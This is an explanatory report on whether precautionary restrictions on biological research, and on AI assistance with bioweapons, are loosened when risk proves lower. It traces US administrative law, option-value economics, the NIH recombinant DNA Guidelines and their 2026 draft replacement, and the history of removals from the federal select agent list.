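# Whether precautionary rules on AI and biological research get relaxed when risk proves lower

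## What a ratchet is and why reversibility matters

A precautionary rule is a restriction that an authority adopts before anyone has shown that the harm it guards against is likely. Governments have long placed such rules on biological research, from experiments that combine the DNA of different species to the storage of dangerous pathogens. More recently, governments and AI companies have added rules for AI systems that might help a person make a biological weapon. All of these rules rest on estimates of what a malicious or careless person could do, and those estimates change. A danger may turn out to be smaller than the rule-makers assumed, or as large or larger. For AI and biology, the evidence from 2025 and 2026 points both ways. When a danger proves smaller, it is not obvious whether anyone will lift the restriction, who would do so, how quickly, or for what reason.

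One common answer is that restrictions behave like a ratchet, a wheel that turns one way and locks against turning back. In regulation, the ratchet effect is the tendency of restrictions to tighten when perceived risk rises and not to loosen equally when it falls. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, a study of American states during the COVID-19 pandemic, applies the term to emergency policies that stay in force well after the emergency. The economic historian Robert Higgs had already applied it to whole governments. According to Higgs in *The Ratchet effect*, governments shrink after a crisis but stay larger than they would have been without it. The effect has exceptions. A Hoover Institution commentary noted that federal and state governments also removed regulations during the pandemic, though its author could not tell how many of the removals would last.

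Under this definition, anyone who claims to have found a ratchet has to show that perceived risk fell and that the rule was not relaxed in response. The existence of an old, strict rule doesn't prove this.

A rule that was too strict from the start is a different problem from a ratchet. Its mistake lies in the original judgement, and better analysis before adoption would have prevented it. A ratchet can take hold of a rule that was sensible when it began. A rule was not necessarily an error because the danger never came, though people often reason this way and so confuse the two problems. The law professor Yoon-Ho Alex Lee illustrates the point in *The Stochastic Nature of Cost-Benefit Analysis* with a fair die, which has an expected value of 3.5 even if someone rolls a 1. A low roll does call for a fresh decision in light of the result, and a ratchet is a failure at that later step.

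A rule that stays because the risk remains is also not a ratchet. This case is harder to distinguish from a ratchet in practice. If nobody has misused a restricted pathogen in twenty years, the pathogen may be hard to misuse, or the restriction may be working. Better evidence comes from places that never had the rule, from direct measurement of the hazard, or from trials of what people can do with the material or tool. Without such evidence, a rule's age is very weak evidence about whether it is still needed.

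### How a restriction ends or shrinks

Suppose a rule requires laboratories to get federal approval for any experiment on fifty listed pathogens. The agency could deliberately withdraw the rule, which is called repeal or rollback. It could relax the rule by cutting the list to thirty pathogens or by requiring notification instead of approval. An exemption is a narrower kind of relaxation. For example, vaccine laboratories might no longer need approval while everyone else still did, though the exempt laboratories would depend on the agency's continued goodwill. If the rule had an end date and nobody renewed it, it would lapse. Because this can happen through inaction, without any finding that the risk has fallen, a lapse is weak evidence that anyone weighed the risk.

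Replacement is the form most likely to mislead. Suppose the agency repeals the fifty-pathogen rule and on the same day issues another, which covers every pathogen but requires approval only for experiments likely to make one more dangerous. The agency could truthfully announce that the old rule is gone, but a laboratory working with an unlisted microbe now needs approval for such experiments, which it did not need the day before. If the new rule also adds penalties or drops the deadline by which officials must answer, the rules as a whole may well be tighter. Because a simple count of repeals will overstate how much the rules have loosened, the only safe method is to compare what each group had to do before and after.

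Under American administrative law, an agency normally ends a rule by replacing it. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021), a report for Congress by the Congressional Research Service, explains that an agency rescinds a rule by issuing a new one, which may keep or amend parts of the old. When a court strikes a rule down, by contrast, the law ordinarily returns to its state before the rule.

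### Who can undo each legal form

How hard a restriction is to remove depends a good deal on its legal form. The table lists the main forms in the United States.

| Legal form | Who can undo it | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress; a court, if the statute is unconstitutional | A new act, with the president's signature or a vote to override a veto |
| Agency regulation | The agency; Congress; a court, if the rule is unlawful | A new rulemaking, an act or fast-track resolution of Congress, or a judgment |
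| Agency guidance | The agency | Usually a decision by the agency, without public comment |
| Funding condition | The funding agency; Congress, if it wrote the condition into law | New terms for grants or contracts |
| Executive order | The sitting president; Congress or a court in some cases | Usually a new order |
| Company policy | The company | An internal decision, within the limits of law and contract |

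A regulation is the form of rule that requires the most procedure. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to bind the public must publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones, and publish a final text with its reasons, generally at least 30 days before the text takes effect. Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025) states that, as a general principle, an agency must use the same process to undo a rule as it used to make it. Bowers and Sheffner report that courts have held that suspending a published rule's effective date amounts to amending the rule, so an agency generally cannot avoid the procedure by putting a rule on hold.

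Courts also apply the same scrutiny to repealing a rule as to adopting one. The agency must give good reasons for changing course, address earlier factual findings that support the old rule, and consider people who have relied on it. An agency that once published a finding that certain experiments endanger the public must explain what has changed, and new evidence of lower risk is the best support it can offer. A laboratory that spent heavily on containment to comply may argue that it relied on the rule.

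The law formally treats tightening and loosening alike, except that a rule relieving a restriction can skip the 30-day wait. But requiring the same procedure for both still protects whatever rule is already in place, and agencies can add rules faster in an emergency. An agency with "good cause", such as a danger that would grow during a comment period, may issue an interim final rule at once and take comments afterwards. It is then supposed to replace the interim rule with a final one. Most agencies do not, according to research that Bowers and Sheffner cite, and the interim rule stays in force. Repealing it later generally takes the full procedure unless the agency can show good cause again. A restriction can therefore take effect within days and take far longer to remove, even if nobody intended that.

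The other forms are easier to undo. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts grants and contracts from notice and comment, so a funding agency can usually change its conditions quickly. The same exemption removes the Act's right to petition for a rulemaking, so a researcher who thinks a condition is obsolete has one fewer way to make the agency reconsider it. A new administration can typically rescind guidance documents more easily than it can repeal a regulation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions*. A president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, but that does not by itself repeal regulations that agencies have issued to carry it out. A company can drop its own policy without giving a reason.

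Even when a rule is easy to remove, its removal may not depend on the evidence. Bowers and Sheffner observe that many rules are suspended or withdrawn because of White House directives, which recent presidents have typically issued soon after taking office. A restriction removed this way is removed because of an election, whether or not the risk has changed.

### The value of keeping options open

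The economic argument for restricting first and learning afterwards goes back to two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered economic activities whose environmental costs are uncertain and permanent. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring highway around Paris that would destroy public forest. All three economists found that an official who works from today's best estimate, and ignores the chance of learning more, will approve the irreversible project too readily. If the official leaves the forest alone this year, the highway can still be built next year, when people may know better what the forest is worth. The value of keeping that choice open, which is lost by building now, is called option value, and it exists even for a decision-maker with no aversion to risk. The result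 is clearest for all-or-nothing decisions; later work found that it can fail when the decision-maker can choose how much to develop.

*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) applies the argument to regulation, where the irreversible step may be a failure to act. Its example is a lake taking in polluted water. If regulators control the pollution and then learn that the lake was never near a threshold, the pollution can resume. If they wait and the trout die out, a less desirable species may replace them, and cleaning the water will not bring the trout back. Biological research has a similar asymmetry, because a laboratory can run a postponed experiment later, but nobody can take back a published method for making a virus more transmissible.

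The argument assumes that the activity can resume. A restriction that nobody will ever lift is itself irreversible, and the option value it destroys should be counted against it. Lee makes this point in urging changes to Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis. He wants agencies to prefer a reversible rule to an irreversible one even when the reversible rule's expected benefit is somewhat lower, to treat reversibility as a matter of degree, and to count a built-in end date as part of a rule's value.

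An example with invented numbers shows how much reversibility matters. A feared risk has a 10% chance of being real, and if it is, having no rule leads to a loss of 1,000. A rule prevents that loss but costs 20 a period for 10 periods. After the first period, everyone learns whether the risk is real.

With no rule, the expected cost is 10% of 1,000, or 100. A permanent rule costs 200 whether or not the risk is real, so it is worse than doing nothing. A rule that the authorities lift whenever the risk proves low costs 20 in the first period and, in the one case in ten where the risk is real, another 180 over the remaining nine periods. Its expected cost is 20 + 18 = 38, by far the lowest of the three.

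Now suppose that when the risk proves low, the authorities lift the rule only with probability *q*. In the nine cases out of ten where the rule is no longer needed, there is a chance of 1 − *q* that everyone goes on paying for it, at a further cost of 180. The expected cost becomes

38 + 162(1 − *q*).

This is below 100 only if *q* exceeds about 0.62. The same rule, against the same risk, is therefore a good idea if the authorities lift needless restrictions two-thirds of the time, but a bad one if they lift them half the time.

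If the chance that the risk is real is 5%, the threshold for *q* rises to about 0.88. At 20%, even a permanent rule costs no more than having no rule, so the choice no longer depends on *q*. Reversibility therefore matters most for dangers that are improbable but severe, which is how many people would describe biological misuse. Speed also matters. At the original odds, if the rule is certain to be lifted but three periods late, the cost is 92, still lower than with no rule, but a fourth period of delay raises it to 110, above the cost of no rule.

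Lifting a necessary rule does more harm per mistake than keeping an unnecessary one. If the risk is real, lifting the rule after the first period adds a net loss of 820 (the 1,000 loss minus the 180 saved by lifting the rule), whereas keeping an unneeded rule loses 180. Authorities that drop restrictions at every change of government might score a high *q* and still do badly, because they would also drop the necessary ones.

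The example also makes learning too easy, because the truth becomes known after one period whether or not there is a rule. Fisher and Hanemann likewise assume that information does not depend on the decision to control. But a restriction on research may block the work that would show it to be needless. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for this in *Technology Speed Limits*, which models risky technologies such as AI. In their model, a regulator and a firm learn both by waiting and by scaling the technology up. Waiting delays the gains, and scaling up cannot be undone. The best policy, judged by its worst case, is a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator raises when new evidence is reassuring and leaves unchanged when it is bad. They also prove that, under their assumptions, this is the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later.

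However, that regulator cares only about the welfare of society as a whole and moves the cap whenever the evidence warrants it, so *q* is effectively 1. Real agencies, legislatures and companies have other concerns. What *q* has been in practice is an empirical question, and the rest of the text uses the history of actual restrictions to address it.

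## Recombinant DNA: research rules that were relaxed as evidence came in

The American rules for recombinant DNA are the clearest case in biology of an agency relaxing precautionary rules because the evidence had changed. Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining DNA from different organisms. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of bacterial DNA, inserts a fragment from another species, and puts the plasmid back into a bacterium, which copies the fragment every time it divides. Scientists first reported the technique in 1972. By 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, had issued strict rules for it, and by 1981 NIH had exempted most of the experiments.

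### From the moratorium to the Guidelines

Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH during the controversy, traces the alarm to an experiment that the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was preparing in 1971 (*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, 1991). Berg planned to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He postponed the experiment after Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to object. The virus could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells, and the bacterium that might end up carrying its genes, *Escherichia coli*, lives in the human gut.

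In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Berg asked scientists worldwide to defer certain experiments until the hazards had been evaluated. This voluntary moratorium lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk. The estimates were largely guesses, since nobody had yet observed any harm. A new NIH body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), met the day after Asilomar and spent most of the year turning the agreement into detailed rules, with its members, as Fredrickson later described it, "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

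NIH issued its Guidelines on June 23, 1976. According to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest to levels of physical and biological containment. Talbot describes these levels in detail in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. A P1 laboratory was roughly like a hospital microbiology laboratory. At P2, scientists used safety cabinets for certain operations. At P3, air flowed inward through the whole laboratory, and at P4, scientists worked through glove ports in air-tight cabinets.

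Biological containment meant working with organisms that were unlikely to survive an escape. The lowest level, EK1, required *E. coli* K-12, a harmless strain that laboratories had grown since the 1920s, together with approved plasmids or viruses to carry the foreign DNA. For EK2 and EK3, researchers had to weaken the strain further, for example by making it sensitive to sunlight or dependent on nutrients that are scarce in nature. They then had to satisfy the RAC with data on its survival.

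The Guidelines at first bound only researchers with NIH funding. Other federal agencies soon adopted them, and most companies chose to comply.

### The evidence on *E. coli* K-12

Fredrickson writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months the Guidelines clearly needed revision. Molecular biologists had written them with too little advice from experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to become an epidemic pathogen.

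Those experts met at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and agreed that K-12 is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot turn it into a pathogen. That year the microbiologist Roy Curtiss wrote to Fredrickson that his own experiments with the strain had led him to the same conclusion. This was better evidence than a clean accident record, but it was still mostly a judgement about what would happen if someone put dangerous genes into the strain.

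Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, tested the risk directly using polyoma, a virus that infects mice so readily that even a slight escape of viral activity from the bacteria would probably show. Their team inserted the virus's DNA into E. coli K-12 and gave the living bacteria to mice by mouth and by injection. In the trials that used a plasmid to carry the viral DNA, the mice did not become infected. The team published these results in 1979.

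*Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, including Rowe and Martin, 1979) tested the viral DNA on its own, outside any bacterium. Injected DNA could infect mice, but it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than the intact virus. Injecting 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms was typically enough to infect a mouse. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least a thousand times as much, stayed uninfected. The feeding result was more relevant because the original fear concerned a bacterium that lives in the gut.

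Critics thought the researchers had designed the risk tests to reassure. Susan Wright, a historian of the controversy, drew on the transcript of a meeting where scientists discussed what to test. According to Grist's account of her work, one participant conceded that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but would go "politically in the wrong direction", and another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Wright also pointed out that some test animals developed tumours. Her criticism is a good reason not to generalise from the polyoma work, which used one virus and an unusually weak host. It does less to weaken the narrower claim that K-12 is a safe host for most experiments, and NIH mainly relied on that claim when it loosened the rules.

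A lawsuit nearly stopped the study. Opponents sued in May 1977, and the court did not rule for the government until March 1978. If the opponents had won, the precautions would have stayed in place partly because nobody was allowed to run the experiment that would have tested them.

### How far the rules came down

NIH finished its first revision of the Guidelines in December 1978, effective January 2, 1979. The revision generally lowered the containment required for experiments and exempted the classes of experiments that seemed least hazardous. After that, NIH amended the Guidelines about every three months. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a brief for Congress, outlines the main steps.

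| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment in general; first exemptions; a procedure for future amendments |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some K-12 experiments; many K-12 researchers could notify a local committee instead of NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for further host organisms; fewer notices to file |
| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
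| April 1982 | A simpler text, still mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

According to Johnson, about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so the July 1981 exemption freed most of the field from the rules, though the exact share is uncertain because the exemption had exceptions. In a 2002 version of the Guidelines, NIH's *Appendix C. Exemptions* still exempted K-12 work, recommended only the lowest level of physical containment for it, and kept certain categories of experiment under the rules.

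The first revision came eighteen months after the Falmouth workshop, and the K-12 exemption came four years after it. That is quick for a government, but for the first eighteen months laboratories followed containment rules that the relevant experts already considered excessive.

### Why NIH was able to loosen them

Fredrickson had insisted on guidelines, which NIH could enforce by withholding funds, rather than regulations with the force of law. One reason was that guidelines are easier to revise in a fast-moving field, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*.

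The Guidelines had a flexible legal form, but for two and a half years they were, in Fredrickson's words, "practically frozen". NIH had announced in 1976 that it would revise them often but had set no procedure for doing so. Opponents of the research concentrated on how NIH made and changed the rules. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, NIH had to prepare an environmental impact statement, a document designed for dams and similar projects, which it didn't complete until October 1977. Officials in NIH's parent department then reviewed the proposed revision in detail and held their own public hearing.

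The 1978 revision fixed this by letting anyone propose an amendment. NIH would publish the proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee would discuss it in public and vote, and a named official would decide. Proposers now had someone to apply to and could expect an answer within months, which the 1976 text had not offered. The British had instead started with minimum rules and developed them case by case. Fredrickson saw the appeal of informality and worried that the more NIH copied the procedures of regulatory agencies, the more slowly it would respond to new information.

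In return for the looser containment, critics got broader membership on the committees that oversaw the research. The RAC grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes, the environment or public health. Each local biosafety committee, which reviews experiments at a university or company, had to include at least two outsiders. Fredrickson at first doubted that lay members could judge the science, but he later came to think they had helped calm the dispute.

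Congress, meanwhile, passed no law. Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 alone. According to Johnson, the proposals ranged from licences for researchers and laboratories to a total moratorium until a risk assessment was complete. Two major bills got through their committees, but none reached the floor of either house. Members disagreed about how strict to be and about whether federal law should override local rules. Scientists also lobbied hard, using the new evidence on K-12 as it appeared. Fredrickson's staff drafted the most modest bill, a temporary measure, but more ambitious ones soon displaced it.

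If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, or required an agency to set them by regulation, probably no one would have amended them every three months.

Self-interest may also explain why the rules were relaxed. NIH exists to promote biomedical research, and the people who wanted looser rules were its grantees. They sat on its committees and could run the risk experiments. Companies had an interest too, since by the early 1980s bacteria could make human insulin, growth hormone and interferon. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff had warned from the beginning that the agency paying for the research should not also regulate it. In this case the evidence supported relaxing the rules, so the conflict of interest did little visible harm, but it could just as easily have led NIH to relax rules that were still needed.

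### What NIH did not relax

In April 1981 two prominent scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group of the RAC disagreed. After several rounds of redrafting, the committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for an alternative from the working group's chairman, Susan Gottesman, which kept the rules mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The committee had just exempted most of the field, but it wanted the rules to stay binding for the rest.

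Federal committee review lasted much longer for human gene transfer, in which doctors put genetic material into patients. In July 1996, NIH proposed abolishing the RAC and leaving approval of these trials to the Food and Drug Administration. By November, it was instead proposing a smaller RAC of 15 members (Federal Register, 1996). NIH did not propose removing the committee's role from the Guidelines until August 2018. This delay is not clear evidence that precautionary rules stay in place after risk proves lower, because the evidence about K-12 in mice had no bearing on the danger to patients, and a young volunteer, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene-transfer trial in 1999. The case for ending the review rested more on its overlap with the Food and Drug Administration's work.

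Deliberate misuse was treated separately from the possible hazards of the experiments throughout. NIH (1976) listed the two separately in the contents of the draft environmental impact statement it published for comment. In June 1982 the RAC declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons because it considered the 1972 international convention broad enough to cover such work.

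Accidents are much easier to test for than misuse. An experimenter can put a viral genome into a weak bacterium such as E. coli K-12, feed the bacterium to mice and count the infections. The result is little help in predicting what a hostile person could do, because that person would not choose a weak strain and could try again after each failure. Most restrictions on AI in biology are meant to stop such people, so the recombinant DNA case shows that rules can change in response to evidence but offers little help in obtaining evidence about misuse.

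### The 2026 draft

Fredrickson wrote in 1979 that the revised Guidelines allowed for "their eventual elimination when the need passes". NIH now proposes to replace them with a broader policy covering all research involving biohazards. It released a draft on August 19, 2026, after a year of consultation. In its *Request for Comment* (2026), NIH promises to expand the scope of the rules and to remove "red tape for low-risk research".

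The proposed requirements would replace the current ones, so their effect depends on who is doing the work. The table below is based on NIH's (2026) comparison of the two. Risk groups run from 1, for agents that do not cause disease in healthy adults, to 4, for the most dangerous.

| Who is affected | Current Guidelines | August 2026 draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories studying unmodified human pathogens | Outside the Guidelines | Inside the policy; one committee member may approve work in risk group 2 | Tighter |
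| Laboratories modifying agents in risk group 1 | No delegated review | One committee member may approve | Looser |
| Laboratories seeking lower containment for agents in risk group 2 | NIH must approve | The local committee must approve | Looser |
| Researchers modifying plants | Approval by, or notice to, the local committee for certain work | Outside the policy | Looser |
| Trials of gene therapies that cannot shed, replicate or integrate | The local committee must approve | No such approval unless the procedure carries higher risk | Looser |
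| Institutions | Register the committee and update NIH yearly | Obtain NIH approval of a written assurance every four years; post all incident reports online | Mixed |

The rules would no longer cover a university that only modifies plants, but they would for the first time cover one that studies unmodified human pathogens, although other safety rules may already apply to it. The first request to lower containment for the most dangerous agents, those in risk groups 3 and 4, would still need NIH approval.

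The draft's justification also differs from those of the earlier revisions, which followed findings about a particular organism. NIH now cites the changing nature of science and the views it gathered at six regional listening sessions and in more than 200 comments. These reasons may well be sound, but they are not measurements of risk, so the looser parts of the draft should not be counted as another case of rules being relaxed in response to new evidence.

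As of October 2026, the policy is still a draft, with comments due to NIH by October 19. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page presents the draft separately from the new federal policy against dangerous gain-of-function research. The final version would take effect six months after publication, so the current Guidelines will stay in force until at least April 2027.

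## The select agent list: a review every two years and few removals

NIH could amend its Guidelines every three months because they were conditions on its grants. The American rules for the most dangerous pathogens are harder to change. A select agent is a pathogen or toxin that nobody in the United States may possess, use or transfer without registering with the federal government. Congress required the list of select agents by statute, and two agencies set its contents by regulation, so a change normally takes a full rulemaking. Congress also told the agencies to review the whole list at least every two years, which should lead them to remove an agent fairly soon if it proves less dangerous than feared.

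### What registration demands

Congress first ordered a list in a 1996 antiterrorism act, and the early rules governed shipments of listed agents between laboratories. In October 2001, someone sent anthrax spores through the mail. The attacks killed five people, made 17 ill and cost the Postal Service $2 billion in lost revenue, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2024). Congress responded with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002, which extended the controls to anyone who possesses a listed agent.

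CDC lists agents that threaten people. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the Department of Agriculture, lists those that threaten livestock and crops. The two agencies jointly regulate "overlap" agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, that threaten both people and animals. Together they run the Federal Select Agent Program, which had 236 registered institutions in 2024, most of them academic or state bodies.

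A registered institution must appoint a responsible official, put everyone with access through a federal security risk assessment, and keep plans for security, biosafety and accidents. It must also train its staff, keep detailed records, admit inspectors, and report any theft, loss or release. CDC estimates that a first registration takes 12 hours of a biosafety officer's time each week for eight months, or about $29,000 in labour. The estimate excludes any spending on locks, equipment and extra staff.

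A laboratory must register even to possess a select agent, so a forgotten vial can put it in breach of the law. In its January 2024 proposal, *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication*, APHIS writes that the programme has received at least 100 reports since 2003 of select agents that turned up unexpectedly. Many of the agents came from studies by scientists who had since left, and some were labelled with obsolete names.

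When deciding whether to list an agent, CDC must consider its effect on human health, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines exist. CDC may also consider any other criteria it thinks appropriate. The test is whether the agent has "the potential to pose a severe threat", so it can be listed even if nobody has ever misused it.

APHIS applies similar criteria to animals and plants. Since the 2018 Farm Bill, it has also had to consider whether listing an agent would substantially hinder research on the disease, and whether that harm would substantially outweigh the risk of not listing it. The law allows CDC to consider harm to research but doesn't require it to.

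### The removals of 2012 and the failed attempt of 2016

By law, the agencies must review the list every two years, but it stays in force if they do nothing. They have not kept to that schedule. APHIS described its October 2012 rule as the result of its third review, although reviews every two years would have produced five in ten years. In 2024, it said it had begun its latest review within two years of completing the previous one. On that reading, an agency meets the deadline by starting a review on time, however long it takes to finish.

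The table lists the main rules. Each agency reuses the same title for its biennial rules, so the date is the best way to tell them apart.

| Date of rule | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| December 2002, final March 2005 | | Registration rules under the 2002 Act |
| October 2012 | CDC removes or excludes 13 agents and toxins; APHIS drops nine animal pathogens and narrows other entries | SARS, Lujo and Chapare viruses added; Tier 1 created |
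| January 2017 | Removals proposed in 2016 not adopted | New biosafety and inactivation provisions |
| November 2021 | | SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 chimeric viruses added |
| December 2024 | Five agents removed; limit for one group of toxins doubled | Nipah virus moved up to Tier 1 |

The 2012 rules removed an unusually large number of agents from the list. They followed Executive Order 13546, in which President Obama told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent, to identify the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and to consider shortening the list. CDC (2012) reports that its rule drew on 113 comments about the list's contents. APHIS (2012) dropped camel pox virus and the agent of mad cow disease, among others. Without the order, the two-year review might have led to far fewer removals.

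The same rules created Tier 1, a top category for agents such as Ebola virus, smallpox, plague, anthrax and foot-and-mouth disease virus. An institution that holds a Tier 1 agent must assess people before giving them access, monitor them afterwards and meet extra physical security standards. After 2012, the regulations no longer covered laboratories that held only herpes B virus, but they placed more requirements on those that held Ebola virus.

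CDC based the removals largely on evidence. It dropped the fungus *Coccidioides*, which causes valley fever, partly because so many people in affected areas catch it without noticing. It had proposed to keep a toxin from the bacterium *Clostridium perfringens* but removed it after commenters supplied data. The toxin had been listed partly because small doses killed rodents. CDC now accepted that injecting mice might be a poor guide to the lethal dose in people, and it knew of no human cases. Comments also persuaded CDC to remove Shiga toxins and the bacterium that causes Rocky Mountain spotted fever, both of which it had planned to keep.

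Other agents stayed on the list for reasons that new evidence would have difficulty addressing. CDC kept *Rickettsia prowazekii*, which causes epidemic typhus, until further studies could clarify the risk of a deliberate release. Researchers using the live bacterium in those studies would have to work under the restrictions. CDC also cited past weapons programmes that had investigated the bacterium. APHIS used a similar argument for a rice pathogen, *Xanthomonas oryzae*. When a commenter argued that the pathogen would spread poorly in American fields, APHIS replied that natural spread was not the issue and cited weapons-related work on it in the 1970s. Later findings cannot change a history of weapons work, so it will always count against an agent.

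In January 2016 the agencies tried to shorten the list again. According to comments from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM), CDC proposed to drop *R. prowazekii*, *Coxiella burnetii* (the cause of Q fever), the weak Pasteur strain of anthrax, and three species of *Brucella*. One of the *Brucella* species would have stayed on APHIS's list. The proposal also included new requirements for biosafety and for proving that a sample is dead.

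A year later, HHS (2017) adopted provisions on biosafety and inactivation but not the proposed changes to the list. APHIS (2017) also decided against the proposed changes to its own list after hearing from experts and federal advisory groups. The proposals would have loosened some requirements and tightened others, but most of the changes adopted tightened them.

The experts may have had good grounds to object, but on *Brucella* both agencies later reversed themselves.

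### Brucella

*Brucella* bacteria cause brucellosis, mainly in livestock. *B. abortus* infects cattle and bison, *B. melitensis* infects goats and sheep, and *B. suis* infects pigs. People usually catch the disease from infected animals or animal products and have flu-like symptoms.

CDC first asked the public about removing the three species in February 2015 (CDC 2015). After the 2016 attempt failed, CDC and APHIS asked again on March 17, 2020. CDC received 335 comments, 325 of which favoured removing at least one species. A committee of experts from several federal agencies met seven times between June and December 2020 to review them. The two agencies did not publish a formal proposal until January 30, 2024. The COVID-19 pandemic probably explains part of that three-year gap. The final rules, published on December 17, 2024, removed the three species from the list on January 16, 2025.

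In its January 2024 proposal, CDC reasoned that *Brucella* usually kills only 1–2% of people with an identified infection even without treatment, that it very rarely spreads from person to person, and that antibiotics cure it. APHIS added that an attacker would need a high concentration of *B. abortus* to cause disease in cattle, and that modern farming methods limit its spread. *B. suis* was one of the first biological weapons the United States developed, in the 1950s, but CDC did not treat that history as decisive, noting that scientists had since identified many more potent pathogens.

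Most of the objections concerned laboratory staff. One commenter in 2020 pointed out that *Brucella* causes the infection that clinical laboratories most often report among their own workers, and predicted that hospitals would stop reporting exposures once the bacteria came off the list. CDC agreed that a small dose can infect, but replied that clinical laboratories encounter *Brucella* in unidentified samples whatever its legal status, and that doctors can readily recognise and treat the illness. This answer seems fair, because the recommended containment level for *Brucella* work did not change and the list exists to guard against severe public threats.

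By 2024 few commenters opposed removal. All 37 comments to CDC supported it, and APHIS (2024) received 55 in favour and two against. One opponent cited an incident abroad in which more than 300 veterinary workers had allegedly been exposed while vaccinating cattle, with several deaths. APHIS answered that antibiotics are widely available in the United States and that deaths are rare. The other opponent claimed that *B. abortus* was not a real disease.

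Little of the evidence was new. CDC's final rule quotes a 2006 paper by Pappas and colleagues, which concluded that the place of *Brucella* among agents of bioterrorism was "nowadays mainly of historical significance". CDC first raised the question nine years after that paper and acted eighteen years after it. The law did change between the 2017 refusal and the 2020 notice. The 2018 Farm Bill required APHIS to weigh the harm to research, which may well have helped the case for removal.

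The 2024 proposal, like that of 2016, combined removals with new requirements, including one to report unexpected discoveries and another on treating laboratory waste water. This time, however, the agencies split the proposal and finished the list first, in CDC's words "to avoid any unnecessary delay". They left the new requirements, which had drawn many of the critical comments to APHIS, for a later rule.

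APHIS removed two more agents at the same time. *Peronosclerospora philippinensis*, a plant pathogen that had also been up for removal in 2016, can survive and reproduce only in its host plant and is hard to produce in bulk. The only comment on it supported removal. African horse sickness virus is deadly, but it needs insects to carry it from horse to horse, so an attacker would struggle to spread it. A commenter objected that suitable insects live in the United States and that no vaccine is available there. APHIS replied that vaccines exist abroad and that it has emergency plans. It added that the Act requires it to consider how likely an agent is to be used as a weapon and what would follow, not just whether the disease kills.

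### Whether additions move faster

If the list works as a ratchet, adding an agent should take less time than removing one. The next table compares additions and removals by the time from the first public notice naming the agent to the date the change took effect.

| Change | First notice | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS-CoV/SARS-CoV-2 chimeric viruses added | November 2021 | November 2021 | None |
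| Nipah virus moved to Tier 1 | January 2024 | January 2025 | About 1 year |
| Lujo virus added | October 2011 | December 2012 | 14 months |
| Herpes B virus removed | October 2011 | December 2012 | 14 months |
| SARS virus added | July 2009 | December 2012 | Nearly 3½ years |
| Three *Brucella* species removed | February 2015 | January 2025 | Nearly 10 years |

The fastest and slowest changes in the table fit the ratchet, but those in between do not. The same rule removed herpes B virus and added Lujo virus, so the removal was as quick as the addition. The SARS virus was added slowly, even though it had killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003 and had since escaped from laboratories. All ten people who commented on the 2009 proposal to add it were opposed, arguing that the burden of registration would drive experts away from the work.

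CDC (2021) used an emergency procedure, an interim final rule, to list the chimeric viruses from November 17, 2021. These are versions of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, that have been deliberately given genes that make the older SARS virus dangerous. Laboratories had a month to declare what they held and three months to register, and CDC accepted comments until January 2022. According to CDC (2022), the agency received only three comments, and by May 2022 no institution had asked to add the viruses to its registration. CDC made the rule final without changes in March 2023, according to Ballotpedia's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins rule (2023)*.

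The lack of registrations could mean that nobody wanted to do such work or that the rule discouraged it. Acting at once was still defensible in the middle of a pandemic, since a comment period would have given a careless laboratory time to make the virus. By contrast, the agencies did not treat any removal as urgent. They could have skipped the 30-day wait, as they may when relieving a restriction, but *Brucella* left the list exactly 30 days after publication.

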